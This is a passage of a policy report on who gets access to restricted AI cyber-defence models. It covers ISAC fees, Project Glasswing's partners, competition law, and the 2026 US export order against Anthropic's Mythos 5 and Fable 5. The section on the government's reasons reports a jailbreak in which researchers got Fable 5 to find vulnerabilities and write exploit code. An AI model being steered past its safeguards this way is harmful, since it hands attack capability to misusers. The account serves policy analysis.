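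The Center prefers to count the eligible organisations that paid memberships now cover. It puts that number at close to 28,000, more than it ever had as members when membership was free. The number includes every locality that could join through its state, whether or not it has. This count and the count of actual members may come from different months, but together they suggest that only about one eligible organisation in five had joined. Most of the others could presumably join without paying, so price was not the only obstacle. Some may not know that their state has paid, and others may have nobody to use the service.

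### What members contribute, gain and leak

The Multi-State ISAC's loss of members also gives some indication of how much they had contributed. The Center for Internet Security gathers data from about 400,000 protected devices, nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors and thousands of users of its web filtering service, and it reported only slight dips in all three although membership fell by 70%. In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center judged the effect of the change on its intelligence to be minimal and in some respects positive.

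The Center has an interest in reassuring its customers, and some data may have kept coming from organisations with older service contracts. But if the figures are roughly right, most of the members that left had been receiving intelligence without supplying much data, which supports the argument that free membership encourages free-riding. The departures would also have mainly harmed the localities that left and barely harmed the members that stayed.

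The loss to those localities is harder to measure. Members get ransomware alerts, recommended defences and help after a break-in, and insurers may consider membership when pricing a policy or assessing a claim. None of the published figures measures how many attacks membership prevents. A useful test would compare attacks on localities that left with attacks on similar ones that stayed, but it would have to account for budgets, because a town that cannot afford $1,495 has probably cut other protection too.

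The record on leaks is also incomplete. CERT/CC knows of few leaks, but its record covers vendors and response teams notified of particular flaws, whereas an ISAC sends alerts to thousands of people. Fees do not keep out impostors like the one who joined InfraGard.

### Why a fee can exclude the wrong members

Economists call a threat-intelligence sharing service a club good, because the provider can exclude people who do not pay, and adding a member takes little away from the others. Its fees can affect non-members more than a private tennis club's fees do, because one organisation's defences also protect others. For example, an attacker who breaks into a small clinic's email can use it to send convincing messages to the hospital that receives its patients. If the clinic stops the attack, the hospital benefits without paying.

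In an invented example, membership would save a clinic $1,000 a year and save its neighbours and partners another $3,000. Sending the alerts to one more member costs $100. The clinic also has a 0.2% chance each year of leaking something, which would cost other members $100,000, so leaks have an expected cost of $200 a year. Admitting the clinic therefore brings $4,000 in benefits for $300 in costs, a net gain of $3,700 a year.

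The clinic weighs the $2,400 fee only against its own $1,000 benefit, so it stays out and everybody loses the $3,700. It would join at $900, and the other members would still be much better off. Fees that rise with revenue reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a small organisation's ability to pay has little to do with how much its protection is worth to others.

The other members would gain by paying for the clinic, but each would rather another member did it, which is the usual argument for public funding. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would restore public funding for the Multi-State ISAC at $50 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. That is about $2,600 a year for each of the 19,000 organisations he says the programme used to serve. Whether this is good value depends on the benefit to others, which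 nobody in the dispute has measured.

### Independence and free tiers

Defenders of fees reply that fees keep an ISAC independent. A body with one large funder can lose most of its income through a single decision, as the Multi-State ISAC did. It now depends on its member governments, and the Center for Internet Security's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center* says that those members and its own executive committee guide it autonomously.

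But paying members can restrict what a sharing body does, too. Litchfield said CERT/CC refused to sign his non-disclosure agreement because its sponsors would not allow it. Fees that rise with a member's size also give an ISAC a financial reason to please its largest members, since one of Health-ISAC's largest members pays about as much as 40 of its smallest.

Defenders of fees also reply that organisations that cannot pay have free alternatives. Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026) reported that the Multi-State ISAC had a free tier called Connect and offered a free first year to governments with budgets under $25 million. In June, however, only 254 of its 1,592 members in that budget range (about 16%) had free or discounted membership. FS-ISAC has a "Critical Notification Only" category for participants outside full membership.

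Non-members can also read some of the Multi-State ISAC's material later. Its security advisories usually appear on the public website within 72 hours of reaching members, and its threat reports follow after about two weeks with the restricted details removed. Members' head start is much shorter than the Alliance's 45 days, and for most advisories a three-day wait probably does little harm. It would matter for a flaw like Heartbleed, where a one-day delay was enough to cause harm.

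Public money has also begun to return through federal cybersecurity grants. By October 2026, state and local governments could spend these grants on MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. A town benefits only if it applies or its state applies on its behalf, and the smallest towns have the fewest staff to write applications.

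Membership terms may soon affect access to AI as well as to alerts. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) reported that the Center launched a pilot with OpenAI in September to improve the defences of state and local governments. An ISAC is a sensible channel for such tools because it already knows its members and can help them with the work. But if future programmes admit only paying members, a town that left over a $1,495 fee would get neither the AI tools nor the alerts.

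## Effects on competition

An ISAC's fees affect who hears of a threat early, but a developer's choice of who may use a restricted model can also affect who wins customers. A company with access can fix its products sooner, build new ones on the model and tell buyers that it has the developer's approval, while competitors without access have to use weaker tools.

Project Glasswing's launch list raised concerns about competition. It included three big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and one bank, JPMorganChase. *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing*, a note from the technology analyst firm ABI Research, called the choice practical because flaws in these companies' software could do the most damage, but argued that it also entrenched their existing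 advantages. Both judgments can be true, because a developer that starts with the most widely used software will mostly admit market leaders.

### Products repaired sooner

If early access makes members' products safer, members should find and fix more flaws than similar firms, and buyers should then prefer their products. There is good evidence for the first step. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared public vulnerability records for 13 large American firms in Glasswing with those of Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not use Anthropic's models. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, each adding about 36 a month, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They took no longer to fix reported flaws than before.

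It is less clear that their customers became safer. The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change. If attackers exploit as many flaws as before, a rise in disclosures to two and a half times their earlier number would by itself lower the share from 1.4% to about 0.6%. The members may have removed flaws that attackers would have found later, but the data do not show that yet. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches.

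Using Chinese firms as the comparison group is also a problem because they follow different disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that their behaviour changed around the launch. Western competitors would be a better test of whether Glasswing distorted competition, but their disclosures also rose, especially after Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Glasswing on 2 June. The launch partners had begun using the model by March, which gave them a lead of roughly three months over the newcomers.

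The second step would show up in sales, contract renewals or insurance prices, and no published study has measured these. More disclosures could even hurt a vendor if buyers take a long list of flaws as a sign of a bad product.

Banks were among the first to complain. Some banks without access had asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, according to a source in CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, a Reuters report of 20 April. By then Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had confirmed that they had Mythos, and sources said that Bank of America and Citigroup had it too, so JPMorgan's lead over its largest American competitors was short. The European sources Reuters spoke to knew of no European bank with access.

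Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Finma Says Immediate Mythos Access Would Pose Systemic Bank Risk*. The article also reports a warning from Finma, the Swiss financial regulator, that immediate and uncontrolled availability would endanger the financial system. Nagel was asking for access for supervised institutions, so a controlled expansion could have satisfied both him and Finma. Christian Sewing told journalists he thought it right to limit access for now, although his own bank, Deutsche Bank, was among those without confirmed access.

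### Security products built on the model

Security vendors have the most to gain, because they can sell what the model finds. Showing that access entrenches them would require independent tests in which the restricted model improves their products, followed by a gain in market share. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) said in June to watch whether approved users would build products that others could not match. It reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which shows that they expected an advantage, though they may have overestimated it.

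In tests so far, open models have come close to restricted ones at finding flaws but trailed them at writing exploits. A vendor whose product mainly finds flaws may therefore manage without the restricted models, but one that sells automated attack testing may need them.

Anthropic's own product had a clearer advantage. When Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a code scanner that competes with other security companies' products, on 21 August, it described the model as "coming soon" to its partners' tools. Anthropic had a safety reason for releasing it in its own scanner first, since it controls what that scanner shows to customers. But a competitor could also hide the model behind an interface that returns only findings and patches, and in October Anthropic was still not accepting general applications for such products. Vendors outside its partner group were therefore at least six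 weeks behind. It is unknown whether Claude Security won customers from them in that time.

In June, OpenAI did not let approved users build its restricted model into a product, but by September it listed more than 35 partner products and services that used its cyber models. These extend the benefit to the partners' customers, including many that could never pass vetting themselves, but they also give the chosen vendors something to sell that their competitors lack.

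Exclusion can also attract new competitors. PYMNTS's *Mistral Plans Cybersecurity Tool for Banks Cut off From Mythos* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that the French AI company Mistral was discussing an alternative to Mythos with European banks. Mistral had already been helping some banks look for flaws and planned a product it could sell more widely.

### Experience and approval as advantages

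Early members also had months to learn how to divide a large codebase for the model, sort false alarms from real flaws and get patches through their own approval process. If this advantage lasts, they should still find and fix more flaws than later members once both have the same model. Nobody has published that comparison, and it will be hard to make because early members were also larger and better staffed.

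Some of the experience partners gained with Mythos Preview probably loses value quickly, because Anthropic replaced the model with three successors by the end of November. A process for checking and repairing flaws should stay useful longer. Anthropic promised at the launch to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and expected partners to share good practice with each other. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* said that the company's reference tools and the practices emerging from the preview were available to all security teams. That reduces the partners' advantage, although a written method is a poor substitute for months of practice.

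Some vendors use approval as a selling point. Cycode, which sells software security tools, announced that it had joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and said that the access strengthened its platform "across the board". Escape, which sells automated attack testing, announced approvals from OpenAI and Anthropic on consecutive days. Vetting does not test the product, though a buyer could easily take such an announcement as a certificate of quality. The announcements show only that vendors think approval helps sales. Tenders that require approval, or customers who say it decided their choice, would be evidence that it does. The OpenSSL project anticipated such marketing in 2014, when it forbade recipients of its early warnings from advertising that they received them.

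### Dependence on the provider

A vendor that builds on a restricted model depends on a supplier that can raise the price, reduce the quality, withdraw access or start competing with the vendor. If the supplier's customers stay after such a change because they cannot switch, that would be evidence of harmful dependence.

Customers can lose access to a model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a notice, issued after the US government's export-control order in June, that Mythos 5 was unavailable, and a later notice restoring it to a set of American organisations. A model's quality can also change. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reported that Anthropic had quietly reduced the performance of Fable 5 for customers building their own AI software or hardware, and did not agree to notify them until there were complaints. Its stated reason was to keep foreign adversaries and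 rival laboratories from using its models to improve their own AI. The same article reported that Anthropic had partnered with the design company Figma, then launched a competing design tool. Neither incident involved security vendors, but Claude Security puts them in a similar position.

So far, prices have fallen. At the launch, Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens for use after the credits ran out. By the end of November, Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, cost $8 and $40, a reduction of 68%. In Cybernews' *Reddit cybersecurity pros fear Anthropic's AI plan could hollow out cyber*, an anonymous security worker predicted that the company would make everyone dependent on free tools and then raise prices. Others in the discussion welcomed the tools. Their opinions are not evidence of what Anthropic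 will do, and a large price rise would drive some customers away while OpenAI sells a competing model.

Vendors can also protect themselves by using several models. Escape splits its work among closed and open models so that no single provider runs the whole product. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter essay by a financial technology specialist, recommends that every buyer of a restricted model choose an open one as a fallback. An open fallback works only for tasks that open models can do.

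### The cost of a scan

A hypothetical example shows how much the credits matter. Suppose a codebase contains one million tokens, which the newsletter essay describes as mid-sized. The model rereads files as it tests its ideas, so assume it reads 50 million tokens and writes 5 million during a scan. At the launch price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, the scan costs $1,875. Suppose also that a large partner has 200 such codebases, a small software firm has one, and each company scans every codebase five times a year.

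| | Large partner | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $2 million |
| Scans a year | 1,000 | 5 |
| Cost at the launch price | $1,875,000 | $9,375 |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.004% | 0.5% |
| Cost after launch credits | $0 | $9,375 |
| Cost at the Mythos 5.2 price, without credits | $600,000 | $3,000 |

If the roughly 50 original organisations had shared the $100 million equally, each would have received $2 million, enough to cover the large partner's bill, which it could easily have paid itself. The small firm would have felt the cost more, but in April it could not have bought the model at any price, so its exclusion mattered much more than the lack of credits.

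The number of tokens per scan is a guess, and the model's cost is proportional to it. Staff time may cost more than the model anyway. If the small firm's scans produce 100 distinct findings, and each takes two hours to check at $80 an hour, checking them costs $16,000, not including the cost of writing patches. The large partner already employs people to check findings.

### Credits and funds

Both developers have since offered money to organisations that are less well off than the launch partners.

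| Programme | Amount | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch credits (Anthropic) | Up to $100 million | Launch partners and other admitted organisations |
| Glasswing donations (Anthropic) | $4 million | Open-source bodies: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation |
| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic) | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help open-source maintainers patch flaws, automate scanning and patching, or try new defences |
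| Programme for US governments (Anthropic) | Up to $15 million in credits | State, local, tribal and territorial governments; smaller ones can apply for up to $100,000 |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Defenders with few resources, such as water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers |

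OpenAI's commitment is by far the largest. It would come to about $54,000 for each of the 18,574 organisations that belonged to the Multi-State ISAC when its federal funding ended, compared with a membership fee of at most $1,495 for the smallest governments. OpenAI wants defenders to use the money within six months of September, or about $5.5 million a day. The offer starts in the United States, and OpenAI plans to extend it to partner countries, so for now a water company in Kenya or Peru would probably get less help than one in Ohio. The subsidy may also cost OpenAI less than the stated amount, because it sets its own models' prices.

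Anthropic's funds are narrower. The $35 million fund starts with a few large pilot grants to organisations that help maintainers, so it doesn't directly help a small commercial firm protect its own code. The government programme, described in StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, could give the maximum award to 150 smaller governments, less than 1% of the number that were once members of the Multi-State ISAC.

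Credits also solve only part of the problem. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that a fund providing model usage helps projects that already have people to run the model. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that operators of essential services have long lacked staff and time as well as money. OpenAI's offer of training and technical help addresses the lack of staff and time better than credits alone. None of these programmes is aimed at mid-sized commercial companies, which are too large to count as needy but were not large enough to be included at launch.

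### When refusing access can break competition law

American companies may usually choose their customers. Hovenkamp's *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* explains that a dominant firm nevertheless violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act if its refusal to deal with rivals monopolises a market by impairing their ability to compete. The usual case involves a monopolist that controls something its rivals need, often called an essential facility. Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Facilities* (2023) traces the idea to a 1912 Supreme Court decision that required the owners of railway bridges over the Mississippi to open them to competitors. Courts have narrowed the doctrine in recent decades, and Hovenkamp calls the current test for refusals "virtually impossible to satisfy".

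An excluded firm would first have to show that the developer has monopoly power. That is difficult while Anthropic and OpenAI both sell restricted cyber models, and while open models can do some of the same work. The firm would also have to show that the refusal harms competition with the developer. A bank would struggle to do this, because Anthropic does not compete with banks. A company that sells code scanners would have a better argument, since it competes with Claude Security.

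Past dealings matter as well. In *Aspen Skiing*, the leading case for plaintiffs, the owner of three ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with its smaller rival after years of cooperation, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner. Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, quotes a 2020 appeals court that rejected some defendants' argument that the Supreme Court's later *Trinko* decision ended such claims. That case was against the cable company Comcast. A vendor that built a product on the model and then lost access would resemble the smaller ski company more closely than an applicant that never had access would, but its claim could still fail. Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, in *Antitrust Antidote*, describe an early 2026 ruling that treated Apple's alleged refusal to continue sharing data with app developers as a refusal to deal, which put the claim under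 the difficult test.

Conditions on access are easier to challenge than a plain refusal. Kades, speaking as a US Justice Department antitrust official, drew this distinction when discussing claims that Facebook had opened its platform to app developers on terms that kept them from working with its competitors. He did not say that all such conditions are illegal. *Big Tech's Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall* (Koenig, 2025) reported that Apple, Google and other companies failed to persuade judges to treat claims of customer lock-in as refusal-to-deal cases. An AI developer that admitted security vendors only if they did not use a competitor's model would therefore run a much greater legal risk than one that turned them away. There is no sign of such a condition, and both companies approved Escape, which is evidence against one.

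European law is more favourable to the excluded firm. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. Abuse can include refusing to supply a competitor, or putting some customers at a disadvantage by treating comparable customers unequally. A ruling on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, concerned a platform that Google had developed partly for other companies to use. According to *Key EU Competition Law Developments*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the ruling requires clear reasons for a refusal and accepts only narrow justifications linked to the platform's integrity and security. A model that thousands of companies use through an interface resembles such a platform. But an excluded firm would still have to prove that the developer was dominant, and a court might not treat buying a less restricted model as the same as connecting an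 app.

A price can also amount to a refusal of access. European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta's antitrust breach* reported that when Meta replaced its ban on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp with a charge for access, the European Commission took the preliminary view that the charge had a similar effect. By comparison, $8 and $40 per million tokens looks like an ordinary price for a strong model, and Anthropic reduced it.

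A head start lasts months and a competition case can take years, so a challenge to an access programme may be decided too late to help. The Commission can impose interim measures, but it has to show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The Meta case was only the second time since 2004 that it had used this power in a competition investigation, according to the law firm Hausfeld's article *Reaching tipping point*.

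### Safety reasons and agreements between competitors

Safety gives developers a good reason to ration access, and a court would probably take it seriously. A developer would find it harder to defend refusing an applicant if it had admitted a large firm with the same weaknesses, or if it sold the same function in a form that a competitor could safely copy. Anthropic's October list of grounds for refusal fits the European requirement to give clear reasons better than its December page, which omits those grounds. The Android Auto exception may not fit these refusals well, because it concerns danger to the platform, while a cyber model mostly endangers other people's systems.

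The Sherman Act treats agreements between rivals more strictly than one company's own choices. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on a common list of security vendors to refuse, or let existing partners vote on whether to admit their competitors, the excluded firms could challenge the decision as an agreement between rivals. Current programmes do not appear to work this way, since each developer makes its own decisions.

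The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust liability when they exchange defensive measures or threat information, including vulnerabilities, for cybersecurity purposes. Glasswing partners could rely on it to tell each other about flaws. But the Act does not excuse boycotts, monopolisation or the exchange of prices and business plans, and it does not entitle outsiders to use a model. Its original term ended in September 2025, so the protection depends on Congress keeping it in force.

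No court case or competition inquiry is publicly known to target Anthropic's or OpenAI's access programmes. In a September 2026 lawsuit on a different matter, paying subscribers claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not object to a single company slowing down for safety. By the same reasoning, they would probably accept one developer restricting its own model, but not several jointly deciding to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions between companies.

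European officials have expressed concern but have not opened a case. MLex (2026) reported in June that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, had linked dependence on American AI to market concentration and dominance, days after the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to Mythos. Competition law would be poorly suited to challenging that block because it was a government decision.

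### What non-members and competitors gain

Supporters of selective access reply that repairs to shared software also protect non-members, including members' direct competitors. This argument is strong because many of the companies that make such software are on the launch list.

A competitor without access benefits more from members' work when more of its software is also used by others. Suppose a bank without access runs software with 300 undiscovered flaws, 200 in operating systems, browsers and libraries that others also use and 100 in its own payment system. If members' work removes half of the shared flaws, the bank has 200 left once it installs the patches. A rival with the same software mix and access to the model also removes half of the flaws in its own payment system and has 150 left. The excluded bank has received two thirds of the benefit without paying for it.

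The reply is weaker for companies that sell software. A security vendor without access benefits from a safer Windows, but so do its competitors, and patching Windows doesn't fix the flaws in its own product. The vendor also has no share in whatever CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks builds with the model.

Independent researchers have narrowed this gap, probably without Anthropic planning it. Mosk found that once the programme began, researchers who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in other vendors' products. They were as likely as before to remain active, though Mosk did not establish whether they earned as much. Vendors outside the programme therefore received more help from researchers just as members needed less. However, researchers often work for bug bounties, so a small vendor that cannot afford to pay them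 is likely to get less of that help.

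## Governments as gatekeepers

Competition law limits how a company may use its access list, but it offers little help when a government influences the list. In 2017 Intel could warn Chinese customers about Meltdown without first telling US cybersecurity officials. In 2026 the US government took part in deciding who could use the strongest cyber models, and the European Union spent five months trying to get access for one of its agencies.

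### How a private list becomes state policy

Officials can ask a developer to limit a release, review applicants together with the developer, or require a licence.

| | Informal consultation | Joint review | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials do | Ask the developer to delay a release or limit it to certain customers | Examine applicants together with the developer | Require a licence before a foreign person uses the model |
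| Who formally decides | The developer | The developer, though officials may have great influence | The government |
| Example in 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Anthropic's Specialized Access | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What an excluded customer could challenge in court | Very little, because there is no official order | Probably only the developer's decision | The order |

On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. It gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had nothing against extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers". The request had no publicly known legal force. But two weeks earlier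 a Commerce Department order had taken Anthropic's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

Joint review is harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic does not name the agency that reviews Specialized Access applicants with it, or say whether officials can veto an applicant. The government may know things about applicants that a company cannot find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. But applicants have to describe the dangerous tests they want to run, so a European grid operator that applies would presumably be telling American officials how it plans to test attacks on its own network.

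Export control is the only one of these methods in which the government formally decides who gets access. Israel's defence ministry already licenses spyware sales, but those customers receive the tool itself. The US order of June covered people who send questions to a hosted model without receiving a copy of it.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

No EU institution belonged to Project Glasswing when it began in April. Outside the United States, Britain's AISI had access to the Mythos model, according to Diena.lt's Lithuanian report *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. By June, some British financial institutions also had access.

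EU officials had been asking for access since the launch. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that Anthropic repeatedly justified its limits because of the model's skill at finding flaws and the potential for misuse. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank joined the demand because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks use. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, to call for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice.

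The Commission and Anthropic held four or five meetings, and in late May Commission officials flew to San Francisco. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Glasswing and had told the Commission so over the weekend.

Early reports that ENISA had received access were wrong, because Anthropic had only offered it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeated one such report from the Financial Times. But an ENISA spokesperson, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, said that Anthropic had offered access and that "the conditions are still being agreed". Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source close to the talks who said the two sides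 had yet to agree on a framework for secure access.

Neither side has published the terms in dispute. Diena.lt reported that one open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would gain through the model. An agency that uses the model to search its own systems for flaws has to expose those systems to the model, so Anthropic's 30-day data retention may also have been an obstacle.

The Commerce Department's order interrupted the talks on 12 June. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* gives 18 June as the date of another meeting in San Francisco, but that date comes from one small news site.

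On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in an email that ENISA had "been granted access to Mythos 5 and is testing it now". Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) described months of argument over the type and scope of access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* said testing had begun recently. ENISA therefore probably gained access in early September or shortly before, about 100 days after the reported offer and five months after the launch.

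The US order explains only part of the delay. The two sides had not agreed on terms when the order arrived, and it was formally in force for 18 days. After the Commerce Department withdrew it on 30 June, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine. No published order required this, so Anthropic may have been acting on an informal understanding with the government, or out of its own caution.

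ENISA's access also did not include the newer Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration ENISA was testing. The safeguards in that configuration could greatly affect the results, since they determine which tasks the model will carry out.

### The complaint about dependence and the case for competence

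European critics complained that their security depended on decisions made elsewhere. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* describes concern that EU access to frontier models depended entirely on foreign powers. Until September, Anthropic and then the US government could keep ENISA from using a model that was already finding flaws in software EU member states relied on. The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral responded by starting work on a European alternative.

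The complaint needs some qualification, because Europe still benefited from patches to shared software, and from 18 May Glasswing members could tell regulators what they had found. But ENISA still lacked the means to search for flaws itself, which matters most for software that only European governments use.

Supporters of the early selection can reply that Anthropic began with testers of proven competence. Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, came close to this argument in September, saying that some organisations were "not yet prepared to have the full capabilities". FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that she recommended a "crawl, walk, run" approach. But she was speaking about customers in general, and Anthropic has not published its reasons for admitting AISI before ENISA.

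Some evidence supports the argument. AISI exists to test advanced models and had the staff and simulated networks to do so. ENISA is small, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI rules, began enforcement in August with 36 people. The Commission does not expect its planned evaluation capacity to be operational until 2027.

But competence does not fully explain who got access. ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, so OpenAI evidently thought the agency was ready for a model with strong cyber capabilities. Nobody in the dispute had questioned AISI's competence, yet it did not receive Mythos 5.1, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg. Competence probably helped AISI at the start, but by September something else was limiting foreign access.

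### The directive of 12 June

A few days after Fable 5, the version for general use, went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could not tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone.

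The order created obligations for American organisations too. Even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans, an Ohio hospital employing a Canadian security analyst on a work visa would have had to stop the analyst from using it, including through other software that sends requests to the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to look for such hidden connections. The firm called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

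### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

The government was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could misuse the models. Two reports seem to have prompted it to act. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 find vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating exploits. Officials also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

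Anthropic disputed the importance of the jailbreak. It wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. The government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, which works only in particular circumstances. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic tested it and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could discover the same simple, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

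Anthropic was defending its own product, but others supported its account. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, quoted a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought defenders would normally ask such questions. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later came to see the document that prompted the alarm as misleading.

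The comparison with other models does not address the concern about the group linked to China, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and a group with access to it would not have needed the jailbreak. The government has published no evidence of such a group. If it had evidence, closing the group's accounts would have been a narrower response than an order against foreign nationals, which would not have stopped a group using an American customer's stolen account.

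Some commentators suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and competitors' models could do the same things. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which counts against that theory, though it did not order OpenAI to do so.

### Nationality as a test of threat

Christakis, a French law professor, objects that the order sorted people by nationality instead of by the danger they posed, so it covered a French or British defender protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. He cites a former US official who called it "absurd" to allow exports of advanced AI chips to China while keeping Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States.

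The government might reply that nationality is quick to apply and that officials cannot assess millions of people in an evening. A foreign national is also more likely to be a foreign spy than a random user is, but that is a weak reason to exclude all foreign nationals. If 1,000 foreign defenders used the model and two of them were spies, excluding all foreign nationals would stop the two spies and 998 defenders. If the spies worked through an American front company, the exclusion would stop only the defenders.

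A company's country is more useful for judging the risk that a government will force the company to hand over what it knows. This risk could justify special rules for some countries, as in Microsoft's early-warning programme, but the June order treated Canada and China alike.

Christakis doubts that the order was aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, and American customers lost access too. He thinks the government wanted the models offline and used the legal tool it had, which applies only to foreigners. Several French politicians saw it differently. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it a clear case of a "kill switch".

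The evidence supports Christakis's view of the government's motive, but his argument is less reassuring about the future. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities. It now checks government identity documents for individuals who apply for cyber access, and it could ask organisations for each user's nationality. A future order could therefore cut off only foreigners.

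### The legal basis and its limits

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that a certain export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

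Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the department cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it fits the government's stated fear but does not fit an order that also covered Canadians. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

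Either way, the order depended on treating the use of a model as an export. The argument for foreign nationals inside the United States goes roughly as follows:

1. American rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country.
2. The department has usually understood "release" as handing over something that reveals the technology, such as source code. In a 2016 rule it explained that potential access alone does not count.
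3. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code.
4. The use is therefore probably not a release, and without a release the department has no power over it.

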